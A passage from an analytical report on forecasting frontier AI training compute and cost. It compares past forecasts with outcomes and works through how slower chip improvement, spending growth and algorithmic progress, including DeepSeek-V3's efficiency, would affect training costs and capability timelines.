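The fastest builder sets the record, so the record could keep rising for years while typical lead times lengthen. Colossus could break it after 122 days of construction, while Meta's planned Hyperion site, with a lead time of four to five years, will not affect it until it opens. A developer can also spread its computing over many sites, so its total capacity could grow faster or slower than its largest site.

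The predicted slowdown would also not be visible yet. The lead-time calculation, which starts from mid-2025, puts a developer's computing only about 19% below the old trend at the end of 2026, a gap that a single large data centre could hide. By the end of 2028 the gap would be 56%. If the largest developers are still increasing their spending on computing 2.2-fold a year by then, investors are ordering ahead and the argument is wrong, at least about timing.

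## Forecasts of frontier training cost from 2020 to 2026

Nobody can settle Epoch AI's prediction about lead times before about 2028, but older forecasts of training compute and cost can already be compared with actual results. Four of them include an explicit assumption about how fast hardware improves, so the comparison can test the last step of the cadence model, in which slower accelerator improvement leads to lower training compute or higher training cost.

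Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the earliest of these forecasts in 2020 as part of an estimate of when transformative AI might arrive. In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report for CSET, Lohn and Musser predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow. In 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* extrapolated from past costs, and the AI Futures Project published its compute forecast in 2025.

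| Forecast | Assumed hardware gain per year | Measured as | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 32% | operations per dollar | a $1 billion training run by 2025 |
| Lohn and Musser | 19% (range 0 to 41%) | operations per dollar | training compute falls below its trend well before 2026 |
| *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* | 38% | 32-bit price-performance | a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027 |
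| AI Futures Project | 35% | performance per area of chip | the leading company's computing grows 3.4-fold a year through 2027 |

All three per-dollar assumptions were below the 49% a year that Epoch AI later measured for 2023 to 2025. The forecasters made their largest errors on other quantities.

### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Cotra's model estimates when a developer could afford enough computing to train a transformative model. It multiplies spending by operations per dollar and adjusts for better algorithms. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, with a ceiling on operations per dollar at roughly a million times the starting level. Reaching that ceiling would take about 50 years at this rate, so it makes little difference to the first decades. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra considered the price forecast the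 least robust in her report, especially after 2040.

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. Growth would then slow until spending reached 1% of GDP, after which spending would grow with the economy at about 3% a year. In her model, higher spending therefore drives most of the growth in training compute at first, and cheaper hardware drives it later.

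In 2022, Cotra revised her starting estimate of operations per dollar. She had based it on Nvidia's V100, although the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. She had used public rental prices, although large companies paid a half to a third as much. She had also assumed that training achieved a third of peak speed, but developers were by then reaching about half. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 13. By comparison, ten years of hardware gains at 20% a year instead of 32% would lower operations per dollar by a factor of 2.6.

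Cotra's revised figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at its 16-bit peak for four years comes close, at about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. The same chip rented at $2.79 an hour, the average in July 2025, and run at 40% of peak performs only about 5 × 10¹⁷. The gap between these two results equals more than seven years of progress at Cotra's assumed rate.

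Hadshar also compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, who took part in a 2022 tournament. Their answers implied that computing prices would halve only every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest run would double only every 8.4 years. By 2040, the hardware assumption alone would make their estimate of compute a fifth of Cotra's, and the spending assumption would make it about a fiftieth. Using their answers in Cotra's model moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and spending accounts for more of the change than any other input.

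The superforecasters underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had already cost about $40 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was probably too high, though by much less. At the growth rate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, the largest run would have cost about $460 million at the end of 2025.

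Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that Cotra came close on spending and operations per dollar. Her main error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year; the review estimates 200%. The review also revisits an objection by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had called her model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The objection applies most strongly to the later phase of her forecast, after spending reaches its cap. Developers are still in the earlier phase, so data from the past six years can't show whether her hardware assumption was sound.

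### The end of the 3.4-month doubling

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI reported that the compute used for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser asked how long developers could pay for that growth. They used the rental price of Google's TPU v3, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations). At the end of 2021, a model on the trend would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. If the price of computing stayed constant, a model on the trend would cost more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026.

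They then repeated the calculation with improving hardware. If operations per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026 instead. If they doubled every two years, it would do so in May 2027. Classic Moore's law would therefore have kept the trend alive for less than a year longer than no progress at all, because even then the cost would grow about eightfold a year:

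11.5 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 8.2

They were pessimistic about recent hardware, observing that the A100 offered only 5% more operations per dollar than the V100, released three years earlier. But that comparison used 32-bit arithmetic, and they acknowledged that lower precision had made Nvidia's newest chips two to three times as fast at training. They thought gains from lower precision were close to their limit, but Nvidia has since added 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

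The report described two obstacles besides cost. The first was the supply of chips. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million accelerators went into data centres each year, though they said this figure was probably far too high. Even with that many, by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would have needed all of them for three years. The second obstacle was coordinating the many chips that train a large model. The largest recent system used 4,480 GPUs to train the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model, and some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further.

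Training compute did fall below the old trend. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 230,000 petaFLOPS-days. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached about 20 million petaFLOPS-days by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, around a hundred times what the model used.

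The forecast was less accurate about what would replace the trend. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on larger amounts of compute, but frontier training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year. Coordinating large numbers of chips also proved easier than doubters had feared. By Nesov's estimate, developers were training models on about 100,000 H100s in 2024. Budget limits ended the old trend almost regardless of how fast chips improved. Compute then grew more slowly, but still much faster than better hardware alone could have allowed.

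### What training runs have cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* has the narrower aim of measuring what developers have spent and extrapolating the trend. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released. Few developers publish their costs, so Ben Cottier and his colleagues estimated them from the type of chip, its price and the number of chip-hours.

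They charged each run only for the value its chips lost in the meantime:

cost of run ≈ value of chips at the start × length of run in years × 0.32

The factor 0.32 comes from the assumption that new chips offer 38% more performance per dollar each year, so old chips lose value at a continuous rate of 32% a year (the natural logarithm of 1.38). Adding the cost of energy gives $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much.

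Cost measured in this way grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A check using cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year. Part of the growth came from training runs getting about 1.2 times longer each year.

On average, accelerators made up 44% of the cost of the final training run, other server parts 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Those shares leave out staff and the experiments before the final run. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, the study estimated the whole cost of development. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49%, hardware for 47 to 64% and energy for 2 to 6%. If accelerators make up about half of the hardware cost, as they do in the final run, they account for 23 to 31% of the development cost. A 10% increase in chip prices would raise the total by only 2 to 3%. The four models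 date from 2023 or earlier, and the study warns against applying their staff shares to later ones.

Extending the trend from GPT-4 gives the study's prediction for the start of 2027:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that a single training run would cost close to $1 billion that year. If he was right, costs were ahead of the trend before the study came out.

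Outsiders can't check either claim properly because laboratories seldom disclose the necessary data. OpenAI never published the cost of GPT-3. Megatron-Turing's developers gave the number of GPUs but not the training time, so outsiders can't work out the compute. Google uses TPUs, which it doesn't sell individually, so there is no known price per chip. The study's estimates for a TPU v4 range from about $2,200, based on manufacturing cost, to $12,100, based on the price of an equivalent GPU.

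Estimates for the newest models are rougher still. A contributor to the forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos and a second model known as Spud. The estimate doesn't rest on figures from the developers. It assumes that a company devoted 300 megawatts to the run, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and used 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed for three months:

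200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷

That is 65 times GPT-4's compute after about three years, or a fourfold increase each year. Part of the increase comes from the number format, because the same chips would perform only half as many operations in a 16-bit format.

Under the same assumptions, the run would take about 440 million chip-hours. H100 contracts in October 2025 typically cost $1.45 to $1.95 an hour, so renting the chips would cost roughly $640 million to $850 million. A company that owned its chips would probably pay less, perhaps $320 million to $425 million if the earlier gap between the two methods still holds. The study's trend reaches about $600 million in spring 2026, between the estimates for owning and renting. A billion-dollar run by early 2027 is therefore plausible, but no developer has confirmed one.

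### Counting chips instead of dollars

The AI Futures Project didn't start from spending. Its forecast multiplies the performance of a given area of chip by the area that factories produce, and then by the share of the world's computing that the leading company uses:

1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold growth a year

The first factor extends a historical trend measured by Epoch AI. The second reflects limits on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The project estimated factories could double their output of each every year, but lowered the estimate to 1.65-fold a year because both were becoming harder to manufacture. For the third factor, the project assumes the largest two or three companies will each use 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027, up from 5 to 10% in early 2025.

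The hardware part of the forecast has a mixed record so far. The project expected Nvidia's Rubin to perform 6 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, six times as many as the H100, but it performs 4 × 10¹⁵. However, the project measures computing power in bit-operations, using each chip's highest figure, and by that measure Rubin is 8.8 times as powerful as the H100. The gain was therefore smaller than forecast for developers who train in 16 bits and larger for those who train in 8 bits.

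The project was right that HBM would be scarce, but it underestimated demand for wafers. It considered a wafer shortage "very unlikely" before 2028 because it expected AI chips to use at most about 40% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity by 2027. By 2026, industry estimates put use of the 3 nm node above its stated capacity.

Growth at the largest developers has been at least as fast as the AI Futures Project expected. The project had predicted that a leading company's costs would grow about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. OpenAI also expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and the project had predicted about 10. Epoch AI infers from outside forecasts of electrical capacity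 that computing at OpenAI and Anthropic will grow about fourfold in 2026, compared with 3.4-fold in the project's forecast.

The evidence on world computing capacity is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, well above the project's forecast of 2.25-fold, but that average includes years before the forecast began. Europe 2031's forecast, which builds on the AI Futures Project's work, puts current growth at around 2.2-fold and assumes that the 435 gigawatts of AI capacity once projected for 2030 will arrive later.

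### Cutting hardware gains from 40% to 20% a year

The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report argued that slower chips would matter little for scaling, because most of the growth in training compute had come from buying more of them. The forecasts above support its account of the past. With the 1.4-fold yearly gain in hardware and the 3.55-fold growth in computing that Nesov estimates for the largest training systems, hardware's share of the growth, measured in logarithms, is about a quarter:

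log 1.4 ÷ log 3.55 ≈ 0.27

The AI Futures Project's factors give almost the same result, 0.25. The share is higher if it includes everything that increased compute per dollar. Training compute grew at least fourfold a year while the cost of runs grew 2.4-fold, so spending explains at most about 63% of the growth. Hardware, number formats and better use of the chips explain the remaining 37% or more.

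Whether slower chip development would matter depends on the length of the forecast. If operations per dollar grow by 20% a year instead of 40%, a developer following a fixed path of training compute would have to spend (1.4 ÷ 1.2)^t times as much after t years.

| Years | Extra spending needed for the same compute | Compute from a constant budget, 40% gains | Compute from a constant budget, 20% gains |
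|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| 4 | 1.9× | 3.8× | 2.1× |
| 8 | 3.4× | 15× | 4.3× |
| 15 | 10× | 156× | 15× |

A factor of 1.9 is a large difference in cost, but the uncertainty about spending is larger. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.0-fold a year, it will be 16 times higher in four years, and if it grows 2.9-fold a year, it will be 71 times higher. Both rates lie within the 90% interval for past growth, and the outcomes differ by a factor of 4.4.

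The tenfold difference in cost after 15 years applies only if training compute grows much more slowly than fourfold a year. Suppose a run costs $100 million today and its compute does grow fourfold a year. After four years, it would cost $6.7 billion with fast hardware progress and $12 billion with slow progress. After 15 years, it would cost about $700 trillion even with fast progress, which nobody could pay because it is far more than the world produces in a year.

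The calculation can also give a delay instead of a cost. If spending grows about 2.5-fold a year, a developer with hardware gains of 40% a year reaches a given level of compute in four years. With gains of 20%, it takes about seven months longer. If the budget stays constant, the delay is more than three years, because hardware has to provide all of the growth.

There is also an effect in the opposite direction, which follows from the way *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* charges for hardware. When new chips improve more slowly, old ones hold their value longer. By the study's method, a new chip loses value at 34% a year if hardware improves by 40%, but at only 18% if it improves by 20%. Each run would then use up about half as much of its chips' value:

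1.85 × (0.18 ÷ 0.34) ≈ 1.0

With slower chips, the developer needs 1.85 times as much hardware by value after four years, so it has to raise nearly twice as much money in advance. The amortized cost of training over that period would hardly change, because the charge for using the hardware stays the same. The effect of slower hardware on a forecast of the "cost of training" therefore depends on whether the forecast counts purchases or loss of value. This calculation also assumes that chips lose value only because better ones appear, whereas real chips also fail, and their prices depend on demand.

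### When spending stops multiplying

The usual reply to the interim report's argument is that developers can't keep increasing their chip purchases at the same rate. Nesov estimates that the 100,000-H100 systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, including buildings and networks, and that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. That is a 2.35-fold increase per year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks investors won't pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

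Once spending levels off, only better price-performance is left, and growth in computing falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. On Nesov's figures, the largest training systems will become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that increase with hardware gains alone would take until about 2050:

log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

Once budgets stop multiplying, the speed of chip development matters a great deal. With gains of 20% a year, the same increase would take about 42 years. This slowdown would delay a developer by almost two decades, compared with seven months while budgets are multiplying.

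A halt in spending growth is an extreme case, since AI companies could still grow along with their markets. If spending rose by 10% a year and price-performance by 40%, a 2,000-fold increase in compute would take about 18 years, three times as long as the six years up to 2028.

In the discussion below the post, one commenter proposes dividing up growth as the AI Futures Project does, by chips instead of dollars.

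| Method | While spending multiplies | After it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | spending 2.35 × price-performance about 1.5 = 3.55 | spending 1 × price-performance 1.4 = 1.4 |
| Chips | efficiency 1.35 × production 1.65 × share of chips 1.5 ≈ 3.4 | efficiency 1.2 × production 1.3 × share of chips 1 ≈ 1.56 |

The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the present but different estimates for the plateau. At 1.56-fold growth a year, a 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years instead of 22.6. The commenter expects chips to improve more slowly than they do now, but the increase still takes less time because the commenter also expects production to keep growing by 30% a year.

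With constant spending, that is possible only if the price of a given area of finished chip falls by about 23% a year (1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77). The commenter suggests that profit margins would collapse once demand stopped growing so fast. Nesov replies that removing the seller's whole margin would be a one-time saving of at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, equivalent to less than three years of progress at 40% a year. He also doesn't expect manufacturing to lower prices, because wafers are becoming more complicated to produce. TSMC's rising wafer prices support this view. The commenter's figures are easier to defend if spending continues to grow modestly.

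Both methods assume hardware gains that may not happen. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if purchases of accelerators stop growing, research budgets may stop growing too. Hardware progress would then slow just when developers had come to depend on it. The slowdown would take time to appear, because TSMC says a node takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production. Products released in the early 2030s would still benefit from spending in the late 2020s.

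Spending hasn't levelled off yet. OpenAI's compute budget tripled in 2026, faster than the 2.35-fold growth in Nesov's calculation, although that budget covers research and serving customers as well as training. But with faster growth, spending would reach any ceiling sooner. Cotra's model caps spending at one per cent of American GDP, which was about $200 billion in 2021. If OpenAI's $50 billion budget grew 2.35-fold a year, it would pass $250 billion before the end of 2028.

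Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, has since described a more gradual slowdown. He estimates very roughly that models with 2 trillion parameters were practical in 2025 and models with 20 trillion in 2026, and that 200 trillion will be practical in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. His estimates are for model size rather than training compute, and depend partly on how much memory Nvidia can link together in a rack.

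The supply of chips may also level off before the money does. The AI Futures Project expects limited wafer capacity to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. A leading company can't increase its share of the world's chips forever either. If its share stays constant and chips still improve by 35% a year, its computing will grow about 1.7-fold a year, and hardware's contribution will rise from a quarter of the growth to more than half:

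log 1.35 ÷ log (1.35 × 1.25) ≈ 0.57

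## DeepSeek-V3 and the falling compute needed for a given capability

Slower chip development makes a given amount of computing more expensive than it would otherwise be. But the amount needed for a given level of ability falls every year as training methods improve, which can offset the slower chip development if a developer doesn't need the best model. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on H800 accelerators, Nvidia's export version of the H100 for China, which has slower connections between chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

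### What the $5.6 million covers

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours, or just under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and the final training that turned it into an assistant took only 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

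2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

This leaves out earlier research and the experiments on designs, methods and data. It apparently also leaves out the training of R1, a reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek partly transferred to V3. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's price of about $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

Some people have questioned whether DeepSeek's figures are reliable, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. They can be checked against the number of operations. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek put training at about 250 billion operations per token, so pre-training took:

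250 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip would have averaged about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is 39% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, which is the same as the H100's, or 19% of its peak 8-bit speed. Neither percentage is unusually high, so the reported hours are plausible. V3 was cheap to train because it needed few operations, not because DeepSeek ran its chips exceptionally fast.

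Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower ability, took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3. It needed 2,448 billion operations per token, 9.8 times as many as V3. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so operations per token account for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours.

V3's gain looks smaller when compared with GPT-4. V3 was released 21 months after GPT-4 and used a little under a fifth of its estimated 2 × 10²⁵ training operations. That is a 2.6-fold reduction per year, which understates the rate of progress because V3 was also the better model.

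### How DeepSeek saved operations and memory

Most of the savings came from using only part of the network for each token. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the weights belong to smaller sub-networks called experts. In each layer that contains experts, the model sends a token to the eight it scores as most suitable, plus one expert that processes every token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, which accounts for most of the 250 billion operations per token.

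This design reduces arithmetic but not memory, since the chips still have to store all 671 billion weights. It also adds communication, because the experts are on different chips. In V3's training, moving data between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data for one batch of text while processing another, and nearly all of the communication overlapped with calculation as a result.

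The experts also need similar amounts of work, or some chips sit idle while others fall behind. After each training step, DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

Another technique saves memory when the model is running. To produce the next token, a language model uses stored data, called keys and values, about every earlier token. V3 compresses these into a short list of numbers and reconstructs them when needed. It stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The same chip can serve more users or longer conversations, but training costs hardly change.

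Training mostly in 8 bits instead of 16 also saved time and halved the memory needed for weights. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the change raised the prediction error by less than 0.25%. The H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. To fix this, DeepSeek moved the running total to the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits after every 128 terms.

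Software thus made up for several weaknesses of the restricted chips, but mixture-of-experts models still depend heavily on fast connections between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that such a model has a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second for each user over a standard server network, and about 1,200 on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Delays to such racks could therefore matter more for these models than delays to a new process node.

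Later open models have continued to improve without using more compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses data that include DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same as V3's. No earlier model in the data had reached V3.2-Exp's score with so little compute.

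OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this and similar comparisons to estimate a two- to fivefold improvement in compute efficiency per year.

Comparing the training compute of models with similar capability can exaggerate the savings, because a small model may learn from the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of its training compute. The usual count of training compute includes only the smaller model, even though the larger one had to be trained first.

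### How fast the required compute falls

The longest record comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and his colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year, and that the gain over the whole period was about 22,000-fold.

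Their model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But developers with more compute often have better methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Ho has since acknowledged that correcting for this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish new models, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then related capability to compute:

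capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, because the models in a family share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of:

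e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

The result depends strongly on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and statistical uncertainty widens the range to 1–50. Total capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year, so better methods account for a little over half of the progress and additional compute for the rest.

MIRI estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell much faster, by 16- to 60-fold a year, for models from 2023 to 2025. Its researcher used an index of ten benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, he measured how fast the required compute fell, using only models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

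The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, some of them based on only two or three models. A commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Leaving both out reduced the average to 44-fold but did not change the median. The commenter added that newer models may be better adapted to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use less training compute but more compute for each answer. He still forecast a roughly 13-fold reduction over the following year, compared with the post's forecast of 20-fold, which had an 80% range of 2 to 200.

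MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. It can be faster than progress in the best models, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's outputs. Forecasts of the compute needed for older capabilities should therefore use a higher rate than forecasts of the frontier. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold, but its author stresses that the evidence is weak.

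### The effect of slower chips on a fixed capability

The cost of a fixed capability falls by the algorithmic gain multiplied by the gain in operations per dollar. Suppose that better methods cut the required compute threefold a year, close to the historical estimate. If hardware improves by 40% a year, the cost after one year is:

1 ÷ (3 × 1.4) ≈ 0.24 of the original, a fall of 76%

If hardware improves by only 20% a year, the cost falls by 72% a year. After four years, a $100 million run would cost about $320,000 with the faster hardware progress and $600,000 with the slower. The ratio of the two costs doesn't depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, but the time to reach a given price does.

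| Algorithmic gain per year | Yearly fall in cost, 40% hardware gains | Yearly fall in cost, 20% hardware gains | Years until cost falls to 1%, 40% gains | Years until cost falls to 1%, 20% gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 17% | 13.7 | 25.3 |
| 2× | 64% | 58% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 3× | 76% | 72% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 10× | 93% | 92% | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Slower chip development would delay a hundredfold price reduction by more than 11 years without algorithmic progress, but by about five months with a threefold algorithmic gain. The uncertainty about algorithms matters more than the slowdown, since a twofold gain instead of a threefold one adds more than a year.

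### Why the best model still costs more every year

A falling price for a fixed capability doesn't make the best model cheaper, because leading developers generally use better methods to build more capable models. Pilz and colleagues call this the "performance effect."

Suppose the best model costs $100 million to train today and the cost of the largest runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. In three years, the best model would cost about $1.4 billion to train, while a model as good as today's best would cost $1.3 million.

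Better methods can increase demand for compute because they make each additional operation more valuable. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His complaint suggests that DeepSeek wanted more compute than a low-cost model would need.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation so far treats algorithmic and hardware progress as independent, but they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

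The gains also overlapped, so changing everything together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement over a pre-2017 design, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual results. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, still roughly 290 times too small to account for the full improvement.

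Much of the missing gain may depend on scale. Language models before 2017 mostly used a design called the LSTM, which developers then replaced with the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less for a harder one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of a typical notable model's training compute in 2023:

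| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total, and both bring larger gains at larger scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the decade, while hardware that doubled every two years would have improved 32-fold. Algorithms therefore improved much faster than hardware for large developers, but perhaps not for small ones.

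These results come from models with at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test data, which the newsletter considers a major source of recent progress. Data quality may explain why models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But if the scale effect is real, part of what earlier studies counted as algorithmic progress came from growth in computing, which made existing inventions more valuable.

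It would also limit how far the cost of a fixed capability can fall. As the required compute shrinks, it falls into the range where the transformer has less of an advantage. The threefold yearly gain may then be too optimistic for a long-term forecast.

### Slower compute growth and slower algorithms

Researchers also need compute to find better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past inventions, which found that the most important ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Small experiments can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other methods, like the transformer, may look only modestly useful until somebody tries them on a large model.

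Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this dependence. They measure ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

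rate of increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ describes how much more progress additional experiments bring, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that A grows at a steady percentage rate only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ. In the long run, this gives:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute, the logarithmic growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the logarithmic growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizon.

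One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The forecast assumes that operations per dollar keep improving at the 2018 to 2025 rate, so the delays come from slower growth in spending, not from slower chips. Suppose that each year spending multiplies by 2.5, hardware improves by 40% and algorithms improve threefold. The table, based on the same equations, shows how slower chips would affect the cost of a fixed capability if the growth of algorithms stays proportional to the growth of compute.

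| Growth in spending | Hardware gain per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Yearly fall in cost of a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 40% | 3.0× | 76% |
| 2.5× | 20% | 2.6× | 68% |
| None | 40% | 1.3× | 47% |
| None | 20% | 1.2× | 29% |

While spending is growing rapidly, the dependence roughly doubles the effect of slower chips, from 4 percentage points to 8. Once spending stops growing, algorithmic progress slows sharply even with good hardware, and slower chips make a large difference.

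These figures depend on the assumption that growth in compute causes growth in time horizon. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, since any two steady growth rates have a constant ratio. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizon rises with training compute similarly in both. This supports the assumed benefit of training compute, but not the assumption that progress in algorithms requires more experiments.

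They also estimate that if research staff matter as well as compute, and the number of staff keeps growing, halving compute growth would slow growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If additional compute brings diminishing returns, for which the largest models in their data provide weak evidence, the delay for week-long tasks would rise from two years to seven.
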